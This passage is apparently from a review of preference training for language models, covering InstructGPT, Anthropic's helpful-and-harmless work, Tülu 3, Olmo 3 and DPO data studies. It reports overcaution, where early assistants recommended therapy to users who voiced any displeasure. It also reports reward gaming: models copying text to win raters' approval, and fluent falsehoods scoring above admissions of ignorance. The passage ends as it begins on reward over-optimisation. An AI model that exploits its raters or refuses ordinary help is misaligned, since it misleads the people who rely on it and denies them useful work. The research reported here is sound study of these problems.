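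Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually true to the source, and a rater can check it quickly. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for the imitation model, so the raters had a good reason for their choice. But the raters also preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human summary of it 89 to 97% of the time, and the researchers concluded that raters were judging a different quality from the one the researchers had wanted the model to learn. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the raters 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time.

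The model trained first to imitate human summaries and then on preferences copied far less, but raters preferred the model that copied more. A developer relying only on those ratings would have concluded that training on human summaries first makes the model worse.

### Summaries with better-supervised raters

OpenAI tried again with more attention to the raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the work. They also trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. When choosing between two summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

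"Learning to summarize from human feedback" collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. It measured each model by how often raters preferred its summary to the one the post's author wrote. A preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger trained only to imitate the authors' summaries won 43%. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70% of the time.

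The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which cover more of a post. After correcting for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and gave the top mark to 45% of the preference-trained model's summaries, 20% of the imitation model's and 23% of the human-written ones.

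The improvement carried over to news articles, though the model had not been trained on them. Its summaries were only about half as long as those of a model trained on news summaries, but scored almost as well. The model had evidently learned something general about summarising from raters' choices about Reddit posts.

The imitation model was a weaker baseline than it could have been, however. It learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the preference-trained model also drew on thousands of hours of careful, paid judgement. A fairer baseline would have imitated summaries that the same raters had spent the same number of hours writing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford this test. Their result shows that training on comparisons can improve on a large set of examples of uneven quality, but not that comparisons are a better use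 of money than good examples.

### InstructGPT and the 100-fold size difference

Summarising is a single task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models. About 46% of the prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and 12% were questions without a source text. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters:

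| Step | What people supplied | Prompts for training | Prompts for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | A written answer | 12,725 | 1,653 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 17,887 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing beyond the prompt | 31,144 | 16,185 |

These counts also show that Huyen's figure for the reward model's data is higher than Lambert's because hers includes the prompts that OpenAI set aside for validation.

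In the most famous result, raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But this GPT-3 was a base model, while InstructGPT had gone through both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison measures only the combined effect of the two stages.

Other comparisons in the paper come closer to separating them. The largest InstructGPT model won these shares against opponents of its own size:

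| Opponent with 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's share of wins |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that put it into an instruction-following mode | 71% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a collection of public language tasks | 79% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a similar collection | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the contractors' written answers | 73% |

Only the last opponent had the same instruction tuning as InstructGPT, so 73% is the best measure of what the preference stage added. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly divide the total gain in approval between the two stages. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, and its 73% win rate (73.4% unrounded) against the instruction-tuned model corresponds to a gap of 1.02. By this estimate, preference training supplied a little under 60% of the gain and instruction tuning the rest, and the instruction-tuned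 model would have beaten plain GPT-3 about 67% of the time.

The division is only approximate. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 with the special prompt comes out slightly above the instruction-tuned model, but OpenAI's raters ranked it lower. The margins of error, three percentage points on the 85% and four on the 71%, are wide enough to explain the difference.

The share of the improvement credited to preference training also depends on the instruction data. OpenAI tuned the T0 and FLAN models on about a million examples each, yet they did worse than the model tuned on fewer than 13,000 prompts with the contractors' answers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Preference training would have shown a larger gain if it had been tested against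 the FLAN model.

The preference stage also received more resources than instruction tuning. It used more than twice as many prompts with human labels and, for the largest model, about 12 times as much computing power. However, the instruction-tuned model also benefited a little from the raters' rankings, because OpenAI used the reward model to choose its best version.

### Truthfulness by stage

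TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, measures the effect of each training stage without relying on which answers raters liked. With ordinary question-and-answer prompts, automatic graders judged 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative. Instruction tuning raised this to only 27%, and preference training then raised it to 75%. The released InstructGPT recipe, which mixed some pre-training text into the preference stage, scored 69%.

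Instruction tuning raised the share of true answers to 52%, from 28% for GPT-3, but many of the additional true answers contained little information. Preference training seems to have taught the model to be informative as well, but the gain depended heavily on the prompt. With instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the instruction-tuned model gave true and informative answers 26% of the time, compared with 49% for InstructGPT.

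On requests that included source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This comparison is also with a base model, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to preference training.

### Raters who had supplied no training data

OpenAI hired a second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, to check whether InstructGPT had only learned the quirks of the 40 people whose choices were used to tune it. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

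The team also divided its training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the group left out of training and 72.4% for the groups included in it. So most of what the models learned from some raters also applied to others.

These checks rule out only the quirks of individual raters. The new raters had not taken the screening test, but they came from the same contracting companies as the old ones. If people in this line of work tend to trust a confident tone, both groups would reward it. InstructGPT did win under somewhat different criteria from those it was trained on, because OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

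Customers had written many of the test prompts for earlier instruction-tuned models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

### The alignment tax

While InstructGPT's answers became more popular, its scores on several standard tests fell. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, because it is a price in ability for making a model behave as people want. The scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples in the prompt, show where the losses arose:

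| Test | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Preference training with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

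Preference training caused most of the decline on SQuAD and translation, while instruction tuning caused most of the decline on DROP. The DROP decline may be due more to the form of the answers than to lost ability. When the prompt included worked examples, the instruction-tuned model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3.

OpenAI reduced the losses from preference training by also rewarding the model, during reinforcement learning, for predicting ordinary text from the pre-training data. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with no large effect on raters' preferences. A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, even when Ouyang and colleagues raised it to 100 times its usual value in tests on the smallest model.

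### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested preference training without a normal instruction-tuning stage. Anthropic had trained the starting models to behave as if their prompt began with sample conversations with a good assistant. The researchers considered this closer to prompting than to a separate stage of learning. Preference training still produced assistants that crowdworkers clearly preferred, which counts against the idea that all three stages are necessary.

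For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse one. The data came from three sources:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies, usually 16, as chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
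| Preference-trained models, with roughly weekly updates | 22,000 | None |

The updates continued for about five weeks. Each week's model wrote better replies, so the next reward model was trained on choices between good replies and very good ones. To check that the benefit did not come only from more data, the team trained two models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set came entirely from the starting model and the other in equal parts from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. However, there were signs of diminishing returns. The final reward model matched 74% of human choices between the starting model's replies, but only 67% of those between the updated models' replies.

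Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Early versions of the assistant overdid harmlessness and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame their data collection. Because crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

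Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On standard tests without worked examples, preference training lowered the small models' accuracy but raised that of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before the training. However, nearly all the preference comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited the large models best.

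Preference training also improved the largest model's code, even though the human feedback contained hardly any programming. But a prompt with a couple of examples improved the original code model slightly more than preference training did. This suggests that the training made an existing ability easier to use rather than adding a new one.

OpenAI's largest model was bigger than any of Anthropic's and still showed an alignment tax, so size cannot be the whole explanation. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, most of OpenAI's loss appeared during instruction tuning, a stage that Anthropic left out. Neither team tested whether that stage explains the difference between their results.

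### A model trained on approval, judged by approval

All four trials share a design weakness. The developers trained a model to produce answers that raters prefer, then asked raters which answers they preferred. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to use the same raters for training and testing, because a win shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters.

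The results are still informative despite this objection, because training could have failed to please raters, and in some runs it did. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed a model too hard towards high scores from an early reward model, raters liked its summaries less. The reader's approval is also most of what matters for a request such as a birthday poem, though it is a much poorer guide to whether a response is right about facts that the reader cannot easily check.

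Anthropic hired professional writers to compose exemplary conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' 56% of the time. The assistant traced the word "gaol" to a medieval Latin word, "gaolium", where the writer had given "gabiola". The assistant's reply reads well, and Bai and colleagues doubt that most readers would notice its mistakes without looking them up. They conclude that once errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalising them and training no longer discourages them. They had not expected crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

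The reward model learned the same weakness. In its worst mistake on one of Anthropic's tests, it scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections far above an admission of not knowing the answer. Anthropic's staff wrote both replies for the test.

Two features of these trials limit the problem. OpenAI's second group of raters, who had not helped train InstructGPT, also favoured it. TruthfulQA and the other standard tests measure something besides approval, and the preference stage did well on TruthfulQA.

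Later trials reduce the problem in other ways. In PRISM-X (2026), people judged conversations they had held themselves, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. The preference-trained models in PRISM-X had learned from ratings two years old, so they could not have adapted to passing moods, but some of those ratings came from the same participants. The HUMAINE votes include details of each voter's background, which makes it easier to spot a model that pleases only a narrow group. However, HUMAINE voters, like those on the public voting website Arena, compared finished models that differ at every stage of training.

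These later trials still measure people's approval of the answers. A stricter trial would randomly assign people to a model with or without the preference stage, give them tasks with checkable results, and compare how well they did. An easier safeguard is to have someone other than the raters check whether the preferred answers are true, with the source text and enough time, as Ziegler and colleagues did for 30 summaries from each source.

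## Experiments that add, remove or swap the preference stage

Raters' approval is a weak test of the preference stage because the stage trains for that approval. Open recipes, in which developers release the data, the code and the model as it stood after every stage, allow a stricter test. Anyone can give all the versions the same tests, or rerun one stage with a single change.

### Scores after each stage

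The Allen Institute for AI reports scores by stage for two families of models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. They applied instruction tuning on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had judged, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper reports 354,192 preference pairs, although later summaries give a million. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) trained their own base models and put them through the same three stages. The Olmo 3 family includes Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

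Each cell lists the scores after instruction tuning, preference training and RLVR, in that order. For AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the answers with those of a fixed rival model, and the score corrects for answer length. IFEval sets instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. MATH consists of competition problems and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions. The safety score averages several tests.

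| Model | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
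| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

The two teams used different test settings, so the scores are comparable along a row but not between the families.

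Preference training raised the AlpacaEval chat score of all six models, by 7 to 28 points. RLVR then added at most 1.6 points, and in two cases it reversed part of the gain. However, a language model judges AlpacaEval answers, and another judged Tülu 3's training pairs, so the test rewards much the same thing as the training did.

Results in the other columns are less consistent. Preference training raised the MATH score by 9 to 12 points in three models but lowered it in two. The Think models had little room to improve on MATH, but on the harder AIME 2025 competition problems they gained about 5 points from preference training and 2 more from RLVR. Knowledge scores rose by 2 to 4 points in the models that answer directly and stayed flat in the Think models. Preference training clearly improved IFEval only in the smallest Tülu model. In the Think models, RLVR, which rewards obeying checkable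 instructions, raised the IFEval score. Safety scores fell by 2 to 6 points in four models.

Preference training raised the average test scores of three models by about 2 to 9 points, in each case more than RLVR did. Tülu 3 8B averaged 60.6 over all its tests after instruction tuning, 64.7 after preference training and 65.1 after RLVR. The 405B model averaged 77.5, 79.6 and 80.7 at the same stages. A simple average of the 20 scores reported for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct rose from 52.1 to 61.4 to 66.2 over the same stages.

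These proportions depend on how long developers run each stage. After releasing Olmo 3 32B Think, the team extended its RLVR stage from 750 steps to 2,300 and called the result Olmo 3.1. AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and a second test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, its level before preference training. Some of the rewards in Olmo 3's RLVR stage were not verifiable, because a language model scored the answers to ordinary chat prompts.

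### Leaving a stage out

Scores measured after each training stage show how much that stage added, but not how the final model would have scored without it. RLVR might have produced the same gains without preference training. Most developers of open reasoning models had left it out because they thought it matched models to human tastes but did little for their ability.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B Think model by training every combination of the two later stages:

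| Stages after instruction tuning | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO only | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| RLVR only | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO raised the average by 2.6 points alone and by 2.2 when RLVR followed, so overall RLVR did not replace it. The two stages overlapped much more on AIME, where DPO added 5.1 points alone but only 1.8 with RLVR. The credit each stage gets for mathematics therefore depends on which one is removed.

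Each figure comes from a single run, and the two RLVR runs used slightly different prompts because the team removed problems that each starting model already solved. Repeated tests of the same model typically varied by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the test, and scores would vary more if the training were repeated. Half-point differences, like the one on IFEval between the last two rows, are therefore not meaningful.

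DPO might also have helped only because it added data. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by training an earlier version of the 7B model in two ways on the same answers from Qwen 3 32B, a stronger model. Imitating those answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, and scores fell on all ten tests. DPO, which paired each answer with a much worse one from Qwen 3 0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. They suspect that the Qwen 3 32B answers were weaker than the more than two million examples the model had already imitated. The model still learned something from comparing those answers with worse ones that it did not learn by imitating them.

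Some behaviour seems to be settled before the preference stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested the released versions of Olmo 3 on risky choices, where the Think and Instruct models behave differently. The results are consistent with that difference coming mainly from the first round of instruction tuning.

### Changing the data and the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, kept the starting model fixed and varied the parts of the preference stage. They used Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Since they also tested the base model on most of the same benchmarks, their results allow a rough division of the gains between the stages:

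| Version | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Programming | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | Not reported |
| After instruction tuning | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| After PPO on UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 |

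Instruction tuning produced most of the improvement in reasoning and programming and all of the improvement in safety. Preference training helped most with truthfulness and instruction following. Neither stage improved factual knowledge much, which fits the usual view that a model learns its facts in pre-training.

Ivison and colleagues tried 14 datasets with DPO, and UltraFeedback performed best. They report that good preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, though the table shows the DPO model gaining 8.6 points in instruction following and 12.7 in truthfulness. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

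Three of the 14 preference datasets lowered the model's overall average, which was 56.8 without preference training and ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 with it. Training on votes by visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with votes from 2023, and to 58.1 with votes from 2024. Ivison and colleagues infer that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

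The size of a dataset was a poor guide to its value. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 comparisons gave an average score of 58.0, and training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 gave 58.1. UltraFeedback, like HelpSteer, has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. When the researchers labelled the UltraFeedback pairs by the average of these ratings, the model scored 61.0, compared with 60.3 when they used a single overall rating. Datasets labelled by language models generally did better than those labelled by humans, though they usually differed in their prompts and answers as well. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has a human-labelled and a GPT-4-labelled version. The human labels gave an average of 56.2 and the GPT-4 labels 56.9, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large.

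The choice of algorithm had a smaller effect. With identical starting models and preference data, PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Its advantage was up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. On average, PPO was better by 2.9 points in programming, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. Models trained with PPO more often worked through mathematics problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no worked examples, which may explain some of their lead in reasoning.

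A better reward model improved PPO training less than one would expect. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, the 70-billion-parameter version raised the average score 10.3 points above the untuned model's, and the 13-billion-parameter version raised it 5.8 points. But the models trained with PPO averaged 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller one. Only grade-school mathematics clearly benefited from the larger one, rising from 53 to 58. Evidently, a reward model can identify good answers that PPO does not train the language model to write.

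### Good answers or large contrasts

If the data matter most, it is worth knowing which half of a preference pair does the work. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, gathered five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort them from best to worst. They then trained Tülu 3 8B, as it stood after instruction tuning, on different combinations:

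| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

AlpacaEval scores fell by 2.9 points when Pan and colleagues replaced the worst rejected answer with a good one, and by 10.7 when they replaced the best chosen answer with a poor one. The second change also narrowed the gap in quality between the two answers, so they built further datasets to separate the effects. Better chosen answers at about the same gap raised scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical chosen answers raised them by only 0.8 to 1.4. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO works mainly by showing the model good answers.

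If so, imitation should do nearly as well, and on AlpacaEval it did. Further instruction tuning on the best answers alone raised the score to 35.8, achieving almost all of DPO's gain. It did worse than DPO on TruthfulQA, reaching 57.1 instead of 62.2, and on MMLU, where the score fell slightly from 62.1 to 61.6, whereas DPO raised it to 64.8. Good examples could therefore have replaced the preference stage for chat, but not for the abilities that TruthfulQA and MMLU test.

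Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same model but reached a different conclusion. They argue that DPO can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. In their simplest test, which used bold section headings, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about six.

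For a realistic test, they threw out Tülu 3's preference answers, which came mainly from much larger models, and the GPT-4o judgements, which had cost about $10,000. A small model wrote every chosen answer and a still smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. The results on grade-school mathematics and on the average of 11 tests were:

| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Average of the model writing the chosen answers | Its GSM8K score | Tülu's average after DPO | Tülu's GSM8K score after DPO |
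|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The first Qwen pairing is the most surprising, because Tülu's mathematics improved by 3.8 points after it learned to prefer answers from a model almost 10 points worse. Qwen 2.5 3B, however, counts as weak only because its average score matched Tülu's. It scored 63.1 on MATH, where Tülu scored 31.2, so part of Tülu's later gain on MATH could have come from imitating a model that was better at mathematics.

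In these experiments, the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better rather than asking anyone for a preference. GPT-4o's verdicts matched this assumption 80.5% of the time, and using those verdicts instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9. Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs rest on the same assumption, so the gains from its DPO stage are evidence for training on contrasts between answers, but little evidence about the value of asking people what they prefer.

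### Where the two findings conflict

Pan and colleagues' own theory helps to reconcile the two results. Suppose that chosen answers come from one source, with probabilities $P_c$, and rejected answers independently from another, with probabilities $P_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P_c(y \mid x)}{P_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

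In a simple example, a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and it is trained on pairs in which the chosen answers are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40% of the time. For simplicity, all correct answers are alike, and so are all wrong ones. The model's odds of being right start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. The ratio in the formula is 1.5 for correct answers and 0.67 for wrong ones, so at $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the odds by 2.25, to 5.25, which means the model is right 84% of the time. Imitating the chosen answers would have lowered its accuracy to 60%.

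The formula also shows when the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, then $P_r$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the policy matches the distribution of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that DPO is unlikely to produce a model much better than its chosen answers. In a related experiment, where the model being trained kept writing new rejected answers, they found that DPO and imitation gave nearly identical results. The argument does not apply when the rejected answers come from a weaker source, as in the delta learning experiments and Olmo 3.

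Another of their theorems, that a step of DPO does not change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data, fits real models less well. It would be true if training could adjust each answer's probability separately, but in a neural network all answers depend on the same parameters. For example, the Llama model was trained on answers with only two or three headings, but it went on to write 81.

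Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the chosen answers matters. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. Tülu's average score rose with the quality gap between the paired answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that gains continued up to their best chosen answers.

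The results differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Pan and colleagues' clearest gains were on AlpacaEval, which was only one of the 11 tests in Geng and colleagues' average. When Pan and colleagues paired the worst UltraFeedback answer with progressively better chosen answers, mathematics scores stayed between 78.6 and 80.4. Some of their poorer chosen answers may also have been below the model's own level, where Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters. Pan and colleagues' smallest gaps in quality between chosen and rejected answers may already have been wide enough for the benefit to level off. The two teams scored quality on different scales, so comparing their datasets cannot show whether either possibility is right.

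One result suggests that high-quality chosen answers are not enough on their own. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, and Tülu got worse. Both sets of answers were excellent compared with Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. The researchers suspect that the training discouraged good behaviour, a harmful case of likelihood displacement.

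### The case that it is only style

Sceptics hold that all training after pre-training, including preference training, mostly selects a manner of speaking. The 2023 paper *LIMA* named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. *LIMA* tuned a Llama model on about a thousand carefully chosen examples, with no preference stage, and people often liked its answers as well as those of more heavily trained chatbots.

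In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also from 2023, Lin and colleagues looked for the same thing within individual answers. At each token of a tuned model's answer, they checked what its base model would have written next, given the same text so far. The two models favoured the same token in most positions. They differed mainly on stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers. A prompt with a few well-written examples brought the base model's answers close to the tuned model's.

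Several of the experiments above support the sceptics. None of the 14 preference datasets changed factual knowledge much. Imitating good answers produced nearly all of the gain in chat performance. DPO on pairs of answers that differed only in their number of headings changed a model's use of headings more than tenfold.

Counting changed tokens is nevertheless a poor measure of how much has changed. A model that corrects "defeating Al Gore" to "defeating John Kerry" changes only two words in a sentence of about twenty, but those two words decide whether the sentence is true. The method also gives the base model the tuned model's text up to each point. If the tuned model starts by setting out a calculation, the base model will probably continue it, even though it might never have started one on its own.

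Examples in a prompt cause a related problem because they convey formatting as well as content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 stage by stage, therefore prompts the base models with two versions of the same three worked examples, one with the lists and emphasis kept and one with them removed.

### The reply

Lambert accepts part of the hypothesis, agreeing that a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's behaviour and raise its scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval. He objects to the conclusion that little else is needed, because those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. He recalls that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase.

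He also thinks that sceptics undervalue style. In one of his examples, a user panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and one or two points to concentrate on. The replies differ little in knowledge, but the second is easier to act on. This is a fair defence of preference training as a way to make a model more useful, though it implies that much of the gain comes from how the model presents what it already knows.

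Lambert's argument about ability rests mainly on evidence from stages other than preference training. He notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length and improve its scores on a range of reasoning tests. This is good evidence against the view that post-training as a whole is superficial, but the reward comes from checking answers, not from preferences.

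The same caution applies to OLMoE. Its rise from 35 to 48 followed a revision of its whole post-training process, so it cannot be credited to the preference stage. Lambert uses the rise to illustrate what he calls the elicitation theory, that post-training draws out abilities latent in a base model. He now expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training, because developers of leading models devote a growing share of their computing to reinforcement learning.

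Olmo 3 provides a more direct test of whether preference training extends ability. If DPO only made a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, the model from before DPO should catch up when given many attempts at each problem. Ettinger and colleagues gave both versions of the 7B Think model up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The DPO version solved more problems even with all 32 attempts, although its answers were less varied. The team concludes that DPO expanded what the model could do.

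Thirty-two attempts may be too few to establish that. If the earlier model would write a correct solution once in 200 tries, that solution has only about a 15% chance of appearing in 32, so the model would usually seem to lack the ability. The chosen answers also came from a model much better at these problems, and DPO may have passed on some of that model's methods. Tülu's improvement in grade-school mathematics after training on answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B is harder to explain by copying. But Tülu could already solve three-quarters of those problems, so it may only have become more reliable. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to combine pairs in which neither answer comes from a model better at mathematics than the one being trained with a test that allows hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.

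## Experiments on the side effects of training for approval

Preference training raised most models' chat scores and some of their mathematics scores, but it can also make answers worse in ways those tests miss. Raters may prefer the wrong answer, the reward model may wrongly score answers that raters would have judged correctly, or tuning may turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. The remedy depends on the cause. Better labels won't help if the reward model fails on unfamiliar text, and if the raters are wrong, improving the reward model will make it reproduce their mistakes more closely.

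### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training so hard on a reward model's score that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. To measure it directly, researchers would have to ask people to judge new answers at many points during training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as true quality by definition. The experiment had four steps:

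1. An instruction-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of requests. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, scored them, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. These "proxy" models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
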